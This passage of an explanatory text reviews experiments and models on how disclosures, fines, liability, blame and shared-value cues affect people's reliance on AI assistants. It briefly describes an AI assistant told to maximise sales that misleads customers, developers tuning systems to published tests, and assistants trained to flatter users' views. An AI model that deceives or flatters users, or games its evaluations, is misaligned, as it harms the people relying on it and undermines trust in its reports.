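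Erlei and colleagues compared these people with an ideal user who updates by Bayes' rule and cares only about average earnings. They assumed that a person working alone would be right 55% of the time and so earn 16.5 coins per decision. A good system earns 27 on average and a lemon 4.5. With six lemons and no scores, a user who delegates picks a good system 40% of the time, so compared with working alone she gains

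0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3

With scores, she can ignore the four lemons that did badly in tests. That leaves four good systems and two lemons, so she picks a good one two-thirds of the time and gains

2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3

Knowing the scores changes the expected result of delegating from a loss to a gain, so the ideal user, once she has worked out how common lemons are, should delegate everything if she has the scores and nothing if she doesn't. When only three systems are lemons, she should delegate with or without scores. When nine are, she should delegate nothing even with scores, because three of the four high-scoring systems are lemons.

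| Lemons out of ten | Ideal user without scores | Ideal user with scores | Decisions people delegated (both groups together) | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Delegates | Delegates | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | Decides alone | Delegates | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | Decides alone | Decides alone | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Real participants delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted far too little. They delegated too few decisions when lemons were rare and too many when lemons were common. Those without scores overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates hardly improved over the 30 rounds.

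Showing people the scores made no detectable difference to how often they delegated, even with six lemons, where an ideal user would never delegate without scores and always delegate with them. But people who saw scores picked lemons much less often at all three lemon densities, and this earned them more when there were three or six lemons. People with scores did about as well with six lemons as people without scores did with three.

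The scores helped less as lemons became more common. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may have become harder, or that the more capable participants had stopped delegating, leaving the less capable ones. But the scores themselves also became less useful. With nine lemons, even someone who read the scores perfectly but always delegated would have chosen a lemon three times out of four.

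The strangest result comes from the 30 people given full disclosure. They could see which system was right 90% of the time, and they chose well when they delegated, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins each, or about five correct answers out of 30. They must have been right on only about half of the decisions they kept, so they weren't just keeping the ones they were sure of. They did about as well as people who faced three lemons and saw only the accuracy scores.

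People who believed the system was excellent may still not have trusted it, which would favour an affective account. Erlei and colleagues also suggest overconfidence, and someone who overrates her own eye for fake reviews has a mistaken belief about herself, which facts about the AI won't correct. She may also prefer to stay in control, or simply enjoy the task, when only 10p is at stake. Seeing nine bad systems on the same screen may also put her off the tenth. With just 30 people and one density, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

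In a real market, sellers would also choose which scores to publish. Erlei and colleagues note that when restaurants had to display hygiene grades, standards improved and customers moved to the better restaurants, but that when healthcare providers were publicly rated, some became selective about which patients they took. Developers might similarly train a system to do well on whatever test produces the published score, which is a reason to have someone independent choose the test.

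Most users, however, have one assistant rather than a choice of ten, and need to know when to believe it. Nina, for example, could have got 82 answers right instead of 75 if she had known her assistant's accuracy on facts and on puzzles separately. Breaking an accuracy figure down by subject may therefore help more than making the overall figure more precise. People may still respond too weakly to the numbers. Irlenbusch cites work by Diecidue and colleagues in which decision-makers didn't distinguish enough between different probabilities that a machine's prediction was accurate.

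### Doubtful wording and disclaimers

An assistant can also indicate how sure it is of each answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Kim and colleagues, who found that people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". People seem to treat such wording as evidence, as a doxastic account would predict.

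Whether hedging makes reliance more appropriate depends on when the assistant hedges. If it hedges more often when it is wrong, as in the example with odds of 4 to 1, users who respond to the hedges will reject more bad answers than good ones. If it hedges at random, users will rely on it less but be no better at telling good answers from bad. A developer who wants the assistant to hedge therefore has to check first that it does so more often when it is wrong.

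Bo and colleagues tried something simpler, ending every reply that some students got from the tutor with a reminder to check it for accuracy. They report that this may have reduced overreliance when the tutor was wrong. The reminder appeared on good and bad replies alike, so it couldn't have shown students where the mistakes were. If it worked, it probably did so by prompting them to check. This effect would probably fade as people got used to the reminder, but the study covered only one assignment, which is too short to tell.

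### Explanations and sources

Explanations ought to help if users can tell good ones from bad ones, but often they can't. According to Zheng and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations can increase reliance on a language model's answers, while sources can help people reject wrong answers. Earlier research on other AI systems found that explanations made people accept more recommendations, whether or not they were correct. This makes sense, because a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer too. A source is different because users can open it and check whether it supports the answer.

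Zheng and colleagues add that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. A source is also useful only to someone who reads it, and a list of references may reassure someone who hasn't read them.

Explaining how an algorithm works in general has had even less success. When Schmidt and colleagues highlighted the words that led a system to classify a film review as it did, or showed how confident it was, people sometimes trusted it less because its reasoning looked odd to them. Dargnies and colleagues explained how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics, but this didn't increase acceptance. Irlenbusch, who describes both studies, suggests that people may resist algorithms because they are overconfident or want to keep control, rather than because they lack information. Odd-looking reasoning also doesn't reliably indicate a mistake,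 since a system can be right for reasons no human would have thought of.

People also accept answers more readily after exchanges that contain no information about accuracy. Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and getting it installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two-thirds of the replies broke one of the stated requirements. People who had answered the questions spent less time on the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the reply that the questions had covered. But their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

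### Explanations and pauses at the right moment

If explanations make people accept more answers, they might be most useful to people who are accepting too few. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust*. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each made 30 diagnoses. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice and its confidence level, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

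These ratings predicted whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then varied what people saw according to their last trust rating. When the rating was 4 or below, the AI's advice came with a short explanation in its favour. When it was above 8, the advice came with a *counter-explanation*, one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Their measure was the rate at which people followed wrong advice plus the rate at which they rejected right advice. As with Schemmer's two ratios, anyone who follows right and wrong advice equally often scores 1. A lower total means people are better at telling right advice from wrong.

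Supporting explanations shown at moments of low trust reduced the total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and the AI, and counter-explanations shown at moments of high trust reduced it by 19% to 36%. People's final decisions also became more accurate. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well and sometimes did harm. For example, doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none.

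When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before giving a final answer also reduced overreliance, even without an explanation. A pause provides no evidence about whether the advice is right, so it should have made no difference if people were just acting on an estimate. The effect makes more sense if people who trust an assistant don't look closely at its advice, as both Jones and Keren would expect.

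When trust was low, Srinivasan and Thomason tried showing the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared. The message didn't help, and it was untrue, since the system did no extra thinking. Even if it had worked, it would have done badly on Baier's moral test, because users who found out it was false would have had good reason to feel manipulated. A counter-explanation passes the test easily, because few people would trust an assistant less on learning that its designers had told it to point out possible mistakes to users who were becoming too trusting.

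The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, so the extra time may account for some of their benefit. The "thinking" message failed, which suggests that time alone wasn't enough, but its wait came before the advice rather than after it. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the explanations may have changed which participants' trust fell low enough for them to be included in the comparison.

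The biggest practical difficulty is knowing how much a user trusts the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason asked users after every problem, which few people would tolerate in everyday use, and their attempts to infer trust from behaviour weren't accurate enough. A company that earns more when people use its assistant more would also be tempted to act only when trust is low.

### What would have helped Carl?

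Disclosures are most likely to help people tell good answers from bad when they differ from one answer to the next or make a particular answer easier to check. Carl, who took both tablets on a Sunday night, already knew that he was talking to an AI, so a label would not have helped him. A high accuracy figure might have been true and still have encouraged him to take them. Doubtful wording would have helped if the assistant tended to sound doubtful when it was wrong about medicines. An explanation of why the two drugs supposedly don't interact would probably have made matters worse. But a link to the verapamil leaflet, which carried the warning that Ana remembered, would have let him check the answer while the pharmacy was shut, and a ten-second pause might have given him time to open it.

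## Do sanctions make reliance more appropriate?

A *sanction*, or penalty for failure, changes what someone stands to lose, whereas disclosure would have changed what Carl knew when he took both tablets. A sanction can fall on an assistant's provider or on the person who uses it. If a regulator fines a company whenever its assistant gets a drug interaction wrong, the company has a reason to improve the assistant, and more reliance on it may then be appropriate. If a hospital disciplines a nurse for passing on a wrong answer, the nurse has a reason to check the assistant's answers, but the assistant is no better.

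In Coleman's model, a fine either raises the chance that the trustee performs or has no effect, but in experiments with people, fines have sometimes lowered that chance.

### Fines that backfire

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, added a fine to the trust game. Each player started with 10 units. The first player, the investor, chose how much to send and named the amount she wanted back, and the experimenters again tripled whatever she sent. In 24 pairs, nobody could impose a fine. In another 45, the investor could announce in advance that the trustee would lose 4 units if he returned less than she had asked for. She would not receive those units.

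Investors who used the fine got the least back, even though a purely selfish trustee would return nothing without a fine and up to 4 units with one.

| | Sent | Returned | Share of the tripled amount returned | Investor's final holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available (24 pairs) | 6.5 | 7.8 | 41% | 11.3 |
| Fine available but not used (15 pairs) | 8.7 | 12.5 | 48% | 13.8 |
| Fine used (30 pairs) | 6.8 | 6.0 | 30% | 9.2 |

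Investors who used the fine would have earned more by keeping their 10 units. Those who declined to use it also sent more, which explains part of the gap in returns. But after adjusting for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach estimate that the fine cut returns by about 4.6 units.

The fine's effect depended on how much the investor asked for. Returning two-thirds of the tripled amount would leave both players equally well off. When investors asked for no more than that, the fine reduced the share returned from 43% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they asked for more, the fine reduced it from 60% to 22%. Trustees seem to have objected more to investors using the fine to demand an unfair share than to the fine itself. However, these groups were small, drawn from only 45 pairs.

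The researchers then showed 50 new investors how trustees had behaved with and without the fine. Thirty-four still used the fine. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that many people want to punish cheats even when it costs them money.

Control can have a similar effect. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, let one player set a minimum level of performance before the other chose how much to do. Most people did less when the first player set a minimum, and most of them said they took it as a sign of distrust. But control did not always leave the first player worse off, presumably because a high enough minimum makes up for the lost goodwill.

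Later experiments reproduced this effect, but it disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. According to the review *Trust and the Law* (2022), rules set by an experimenter or by one player with sole power tend to reduce people's motivation to trust, while rules that people adopt by vote tend to increase cooperation.

### Crediting the contract

A sanction can also make it harder to learn what someone is like. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes an experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan. One player could keep $8 or pass it to a second player, which increased it to $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. By passing the money on, the first player would either gain or lose $4, so by Coleman's condition she should pass it on if she thought an equal split more likely than not.

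All the first players who learned that the second player had chosen a binding contract passed the money on. After two rounds, they learned that the second player had now rejected the contract, and only about 40% passed the money on. Among players who never had contracts, about 86% passed the money on at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round.

Malhotra and Murnighan think that players with contracts credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. A perfect reasoner would do the same. The sound roof next door reassured the homeowner only because careless roofers produce fewer sound roofs. If a penalty clause had forced careless roofers to work just as well, she would have learned nothing about her roofer from that roof.

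The drop to 40% probably overstates this effect. A partner who accepts a contract twice and then rejects it seems to be planning something, which gave players a new reason for suspicion on top of their lack of earlier reasons to trust the partner. In a cleaner test, the experimenters would withdraw the contract without involving the partner.

Attributing someone's good behaviour to a contract doesn't always reduce trust, at least while the contract lasts. Robbins (2016) argues that constraints strongly increase trust when people attribute good behaviour to the situation. That fits the first two rounds of Malhotra and Murnighan's game, in which everyone with a contract passed the money on.

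Moderate sanctions may do the most harm. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2000) studied contracts in which one person must commit before knowing whether the other will perform. It found that people performed less often when enforcement was moderate than when it was weak or strong.

Suppose, for example, that a householder will only hire a builder who is at least 75% likely to do the job properly. Half of all builders are honest, and the rest cheat unless a court is more than 80% likely to make them put the work right.

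- If courts succeed 20% of the time, a builder she knows nothing about gives her a 60% chance of a proper job (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). She hires only builders she has good reason to trust, so honesty pays.
- If courts succeed 60% of the time, the figure is 80%. She now hires anyone, and the cheats get work and cheat.
- If courts succeed 90% of the time, nobody cheats.

Trust matters even when enforcement is strong. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) define trust as a belief that others are trustworthy. They varied both trust and enforcement in an experiment, and found that more trust had little effect on trade when enforcement was weak but increased it a great deal when enforcement was strong. Good enforcement can make cooperation worthwhile, but people still have to expect others to cooperate before they try it themselves.

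### From people to companies

The belief account, which treats trust as an estimate, easily explains Malhotra and Murnighan's results, because good behaviour under a contract is poor evidence of good character. It has more trouble explaining why some trustees returned less under a fine. Being generous cost them no more with the fine than without it, so their motives must have changed. Karen Jones's account fits this result better. She thinks trusters expect others to respond to being counted on, and an investor who announces a fine seems to be counting on the fine instead. A defender of the belief account could reply that the trustees learned something unflattering about the investor. Both explanations may be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

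The loss of goodwill that Fehr and Rockenbach found is a weak argument against fining AI companies. As far as anyone knows, an assistant can't feel insulted by a fine. Its developer's staff can, but a regulator who applies the same fine to every company is not much like an investor demanding an unfair share from a stranger.

Malhotra and Murnighan's result is easier to apply to AI assistants. Users of a well-regulated assistant may attribute its good answers to the law and learn little about the company. That does no harm while the law is in force, since appropriate reliance depends on whether the answers are right, not on why they are right. It would matter if the company launched a product that the law didn't cover.

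Fines also address only some of people's doubts. Sitkin and Roth, in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, argue that rules and contracts address worries about reliability but not about values. The widower might accept that fines keep his assistant's arithmetic accurate and still wonder whose interests it serves.

### Fines on developers

*Trust as Monitoring* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a fine has to be, using an evolutionary model with populations of users and developers, in which people tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developers choose between safe AI, which costs more to build, and unsafe AI, which exposes them to a fine. Users choose whether to adopt a system and how often to check it, and each check has a cost. The model treats trust as checking less often.

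Users can follow one of five strategies:

- always use the system and never check it;
- never use it;
- check every round, and stop using it after an unsafe one;
- check every round until the system has been safe several times in a row, then check only occasionally;
- check every round until it has been unsafe several times in a row, then give up on it but look again occasionally.

In the simulations, a developer gains 4 whenever someone uses its system, safety costs 0.5, and each pair interacts for 10 rounds. From the payoff rules, a developer's average earnings per round are:

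| Users | Safe developer | Unsafe developer, penalty 0.1 | Unsafe developer, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Check every round | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Never use | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When users check, being safe is more profitable for a developer even if the penalty is tiny, because an unsafe developer loses its customers after one round. The penalty has to be larger than the cost of safety to have the same effect when users don't check.

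But once all developers are safe, users who never check earn more than users who do, so others copy them and checking dies out. If the penalty is only 0.1, unsafe developers then do better and spread. With this penalty and a checking cost of 0.5, the simulated populations cycled between safety and danger. At a checking cost of 1, users eventually abandoned the technology and developers stopped making it safe.

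Bashir and colleagues find three states in which the populations can settle:

- **Nobody uses AI, and developers make it unsafe.** This is stable if unsafe AI leaves users worse off than no AI.
- **Everybody uses unsafe AI.** This is stable if unsafe AI is still better for users than none, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- **Everybody uses safe AI.** This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

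The first and third states can both be stable under the same rules. A stiff penalty therefore can't revive a market that users have already left, because a developer with no customers gains nothing by paying for safety. Users who check every round at first and less often later don't add any new final states, but they can help steer the populations towards the good one. They also save money by checking less. A user who checks every round until she has seen three safe ones, and a quarter of the time after that, averages fewer than five checks in ten rounds.

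Bashir and colleagues conclude that the good outcome requires both a sufficient penalty and checking that is easy enough for users. In their model, though, the penalty alone keeps the good outcome stable, and nobody checks once the populations reach it. This works only because unsafe developers in the model incur the penalty every time someone uses their system. Real regulators miss some unsafe systems. If they caught only 40% of them, a penalty of 1 would cost a developer 0.4 on average, which is less than the 0.5 that safety costs, so users' checks would matter again.

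When the researchers had simulated users and developers learn from their own experience instead of by copying, safety persisted at higher checking costs than before, but it still collapsed at a cost of 2. Their advice to keep the cost of checking low, for example through accessible audits, doesn't seem to depend on one assumption about how people learn.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from studies of real users. Each system in the model is either safe or unsafe, and a check always reveals which. The model can therefore help explain when people should adopt an assistant, but not how they should tell its good answers from its bad ones.

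### Who should pay for the damage?

The law can make a company pay damages when its product causes harm, instead of fining it for an unsafe product. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) examines how the maker and the user of an AI should split those damages when a bad decision injures someone else. In the paper's model, the maker chooses how accurate to make the AI and what to charge for it. The user sees the AI's prediction and decides how much effort to put into her own judgement.

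If the user knows how accurate the AI is, she should pay for all the damage its mistakes cause. This gives her a good reason to think before relying on it. The maker still has a good reason to improve the AI, because a user who has to pay for mistakes will also pay more for an AI that makes fewer of them.

That argument fails if the user overestimates the AI. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. Her effort prevents harm only when the AI is wrong, and she expects that in 5% of cases instead of 20%, so she sees only a quarter of the benefit of taking care. The AI's maker also has the wrong incentive, because it earns money from how accurate the AI seems.

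Making the maker pay a share of the damage can help by tying its profits to the AI's actual mistakes, but it also weakens the doctor's incentive to take care. If she pays only half the damage, she sees an eighth of the benefit of taking care instead of a quarter. In the model, her effort can recover only if the maker responds by building a *less* accurate AI, which gives her more to check. Oytana and Obidzinski therefore conclude only that sharing liability is sometimes better than leaving it all with the user.

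Their result also suggests correcting the doctor's estimate directly. If a disclosure could do that, there would be no case for sharing liability, at least in this model. The model assumes a single seller and a user who can afford to pay for any damage, which is very different from a patient using a free assistant at home. The law is also unsettled. Oytana and Obidzinski note that the EU extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, but that a separate proposal on liability for AI had been dropped by the end of February 2025.

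Direct evidence on how users respond to such rules is scarce. Irlenbusch's discussion of accountability describes no experiment that varied a provider's liability or certification and measured how much users relied on its system. Such an experiment would need to keep the system's accuracy the same while telling only some users that its maker pays for mistakes. If those users accepted more wrong answers, the rule would have a harmful effect that neither model includes. The experiment would also have to measure separately whether liability led makers to build better systems.

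### Paying users to be right

The evidence about sanctions on users is much better. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the football kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong about these details.

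In Study 1, people queried the model live. In Studies 2 to 4, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the researchers had recorded for each question. In Study 5, a recorded answer appeared automatically. Half of the participants in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Study | Money at stake? | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
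|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When people had access to the AI, they almost stopped admitting that they didn't know. Access also cut their share of correct answers by more than half when no money was at stake, so they got things wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

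Marcoccia and colleagues did not directly measure how often people followed the advice, but we can estimate it roughly from the scores. Of the 18 recorded answers, one correctly called a green turtle green, and another described the red and white football kit as white with blue trim, which could have led someone to the acceptable answer "white". A person who copied everything would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. People who saw the recorded answers and had no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, so most of them probably copied most of what they saw.

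Payments helped somewhat. They lowered the average number of questions, out of six, on which people asked for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payments. The share of wrong answers among people with the AI fell from 89% to 81% in Study 2, from 88% to 76% in Study 3, and from 92% to 79% in Study 4. Some of the wrong answers were people's own mistakes, but the drop of 8 to 13 percentage points is the best available estimate of how much wrong advice the payments led people to reject.

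The payments more likely made people with the AI more willing to overrule it than led them to look up the answers elsewhere. The researchers did not record whether people looked things up, but in Studies 3 and 4, the payments didn't improve the scores of people without the AI, who had just as much reason to do so.

They were still far too ready to answer. At these stakes, it makes sense to answer only if you are more likely than not to be right. In Study 3, people with the AI and money at stake would have done better to decline all six questions. They would have lost about 36 cents on average, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI.

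This may be because they didn't think they were guessing. In Study 2, people with no AI and no money at stake were 30% confident on average and right 28% of the time. With the AI, they were 76% confident and right 10% of the time. Putting money at stake only lowered that confidence to 74%, and someone who is 74% sure should answer at these odds. A penalty can give people a reason to reconsider their estimate, but if they don't, they will keep making what looks to them like a good bet.

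This fits the view that trust is a belief, but it doesn't rule out that trust is an attitude, since Jones would expect optimism to keep people from looking for mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to a ready-made answer, or mistook fluent wording for knowledge.

The experiments also can't show whether money made people better at telling good advice from bad. Almost all of the advice was wrong, so people would have done better just by becoming more suspicious of all of it. With an assistant that was usually right, the same suspicion would have led to under-reliance. Shaw and Nave's paid participants did get better at judging advice, but they also received feedback after every puzzle, which may explain some of the improvement.

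*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026), a registered trial, should help to separate the two. The planned 400 participants count objects in pictures with the help of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. They earn 25 cents for a correct count and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for a wrong one. By Coleman's condition, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 33%, 50% or 60%, respectively. The AI's accuracy is above all three thresholds, so people who ignore its advice under the largest penalty, and can't count better themselves, will be under-relying. The trial also records separately whether people view the advice and whether they adopt it. The registry entry lists no results yet.

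### Blame

At work, the penalty for a mistake is often blame, and people may get more or less of it depending on whether they followed the machine. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree, and one of them is right. To minimise mistakes, she should follow the AI whenever it is right in more than half of such disagreements. But if she gets three times as much blame for following a wrong AI as for trusting her own wrong judgement, she minimises blame by following it only when it is right in more than 75% of them, so she will reject a lot of good advice. If she gets a quarter as much blame, the threshold falls to 20%, and she will accept a lot of bad advice.

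Experiments point to both problems. Irlenbusch describes research by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. If they expected to be blamed for the errors of a system they didn't control, their caution was reasonable for them, even when it meant missing good advice.

Accountability can have better effects when it covers accuracy in general. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow an automated recommendation against the evidence. Rewards can also increase reliance. In a study by Greiner and colleagues, which Irlenbusch also covers, people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. Whether that is an improvement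 depends on how good the advice is.

Some people use AI to avoid blame. Feier and colleagues let participants punish someone who had delegated a task that then went badly. Participants were more lenient if the task had been delegated to a machine than if it had been delegated to a human. This leniency gives people a reason to delegate to a machine regardless of how accurate it is. In two experiments by Hüholt and Szech, where decisions affected real donations, participants handed moral choices to an AI more often than to another person.

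Delegation can also hide what people want. Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to request dishonesty from an AI when they could do so indirectly, for example by setting it a goal instead of giving explicit instructions. An employer could tell an assistant to maximise sales, then claim not to have known that it would mislead customers. More accurate information about the assistant wouldn't help, because the employer may be relying on it to mislead them.

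An organisation can remove that advantage by holding people as responsible for what they delegate as for what they do themselves. But equal blame helps them choose well only if they have some way to tell when the AI is wrong. Irlenbusch reports that in a study by Wang and colleagues, human loan assessors improved decisions when they corrected an algorithm's bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information to check them against. An assessor who sees only the recommendation can't do much to avoid a bad loan, even if she knows she could be punished for it.

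## Do signs of shared values make reliance more appropriate?

The company behind the widower's assistant could try to reassure him about whose interests it serves by publishing the assistant's principles, or by training it to sound concerned about his retirement and to agree that caution is wise at his age. These are *shared-value cues*, signs, accurate or not, that a system holds or serves the user's values. They may well make him trust the assistant more, but they make his reliance more appropriate only if they help him accept good advice and reject bad advice.

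### Shared values as part of trust

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernd Lahno and Carolyn McLeod are among the philosophers who say trust involves an expectation of shared values, norms or interests. This would explain why the tenant might not trust Karen Jones's donor, however benevolent she is. The tenant may value loyalty to people who have come to depend on you, and he has no reason to think the donor does.

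McLeod emphasises moral integrity, which helps to explain trust in strangers. A traveller who asks a stranger to watch her suitcase need only presume that the stranger is committed to common decency, not that the stranger feels any goodwill towards her. The encyclopedia mentions the worry that accounts like this moralise trust, because they require a moral motive. Business rivals can trust one another to fix prices without thinking one another decent. Lahno's version handles this case better, since the rivals share an aim.

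On either version, the shared value should be relevant to what the truster is counting on. The traveller has no reason to care whether the stranger shares her political views. In experiments, however, people's trust has also been influenced by shared values that were irrelevant to what they were counting on.

### Trusting people who seem to be on our side

Psychologists developed a similar idea while studying how the public judges hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. Few people can assess the safety of a reactor, so they depend on whoever manages it. Timothy Earle, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich did much to develop the theory of *salient value similarity*, according to which people trust managers who seem to share their salient values. These are the goals and methods a person thinks should guide a particular decision. For example, someone who thinks a forest exists mainly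 to protect rare species will trust a manager who seems to agree, perhaps without knowing whether the manager is good at protecting them. Cvetkovich and Winter, in *Trust in Cooperative Risk Management*, describe this trust as a reaction to people we recognise as "one of us".

The theory separates trust from *confidence*. According to Earle (2010), in *Trust in Risk Management*, trust is based on the relation between the truster and the other party, whereas confidence is based on the other's past behaviour or on constraints on what they can do next. Coleman's odds and a regulator's fines are grounds for confidence, as are eBay's seller ratings and escrow accounts, which let a buyer send money to someone whose values she knows nothing about.

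Cvetkovich and Winter consider trust mainly a social emotion, because people reach it quickly and judge it by whether it feels right. But to compare their own values with a manager's, people need beliefs about what the manager wants, and those beliefs can be false. Trust in this theory, as in Jones's 1996 definition, therefore combines a feeling with a thought about the other person.

Much of the evidence comes from surveys. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, the theory fitted University of Zürich students' views of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In telephone surveys in Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico, Cvetkovich and Winter found that people rated the US Forest Service's protection of endangered species more highly when they thought the agency shared their values. Perceived shared values predicted the ratings better than whether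 people thought the agency acted on its values, or whether they thought it had a good excuse when it didn't.

In group discussions in California, though, excuses did matter to people who thought the agency shared their concern for wildlife but hadn't always acted on it. They tended to go on trusting it if they blamed budgets or political pressure beyond its control, and to distrust it if they thought it should have resisted the pressure.

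Surveys can't show that shared values cause trust, because a person who likes what an agency does may conclude that it shares her values. Siegrist (2021) warns in *Trust and Risk Perception* that most of the research has this weakness.

Two studies that Cvetkovich and Winter describe looked instead at how people responded to news about the managers of nuclear plants and food supplies. Good news raised trust more among people who already trusted the managers, and bad news lowered it more among people who already distrusted them. Simple Bayesian updating would not produce the first result. Suppose one person is 80% sure that a manager is competent and a sceptic is only 20% sure, and both hear good news that is twice as likely if the manager is competent. The first person should move to 89% and the sceptic to 33%, which is a larger change. The finding looks more like Martin and Keith interpreting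 Helen's blush, although the sceptic might also have doubted that the good news was true.

### Sharing values with the wrong adviser

An experiment with human advisers comes closest to testing whether shared values make people rely on the right source. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as canoeing, mining and smoking. For each activity, the students saw estimates from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One source's estimates were typically off by about 5%, and the other's by about 20%. The students learned the true figure after each of their first 16 estimates, then made 16 more without feedback.

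Beforehand, the students had agreed or disagreed with five statements, including "money matters more than most things" and "being sociable is a good thing". A photograph and a short text introduced each adviser. One adviser had given the same five answers as the student, and the other had given the opposite answers.

In the second half, students favoured the source that had been more accurate. Their preference for it was stronger when its adviser shared their values than when the less accurate source's adviser did. Having an adviser of the student's own sex and age group had a similar effect. But an adviser's views on money or sociability are not evidence of how many canoeists drown.

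The cue therefore helped students when it happened to point to the better source and hurt them when it pointed to the worse one. They gave the better source roughly 1.4 or 1.6 times as much weight as the other, depending on which source it was. The best weights for two independent, unbiased estimates are inversely proportional to the square of their typical errors, so someone who knew that these were 5% and 20% would have given the better source 16 times as much weight.

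Value cues may not matter most to people who know least, judging by two studies of a similar question about trust in the authorities. An influential study by Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) found that this trust predicted how risky people considered a hazard only when they felt they knew little about it, but the study had only 90 participants. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and found that trust predicted perceived risk slightly better among people who felt they knew more.

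The difference was very small, and the main test concerned trust in the authorities' competence, not their values, though a further analysis of trust in their good intentions found a result in the same direction. Pauer and colleagues also found signs that trust matters more to people who feel they have little control over a hazard, but they hadn't planned that test in detail. Until someone tests the idea with AI assistants, it's not safe to assume that teaching users more about a subject will stop them from being swayed by an assistant that seems to be on their side.

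### Performance trust and moral trust

Psychologists have applied a similar division to AI. Everett and colleagues distinguish *performance trust*, the trust that a system works accurately and reliably, from *moral trust*, the trust that it is ethical and sincere. People can have moral trust in an AI system even if it has no morals, because moral trust describes how people judge the system.

Performance and morality both seem to contribute to overall trust, but in different proportions for different systems. In one study of 20 systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust in Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. This seems sensible, since a driver wants the quickest route and signs of sincerity in a map would probably add little.

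Moral trust isn't quite the same as thinking that a system shares one's values, since people don't always want a system to be good. Everett and colleagues report that people trust self-driving cars more when the cars protect passengers than when they protect pedestrians, and are less likely to call an AI's decision unjust when they gain from it. An employee who wants to pad his expenses may therefore warm to an assistant because it shares his willingness to cheat, though other people would have reason to object to its values.

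An assistant can deserve trust in its motives but not in its competence, or the reverse. It might be honest but poor at chemistry, or excellent at chemistry but designed to sell vitamins. Users risk treating evidence of one as evidence of the other, as Dora did when she trusted an assistant about medicines because she liked its calm voice.

### Explanations that express integrity

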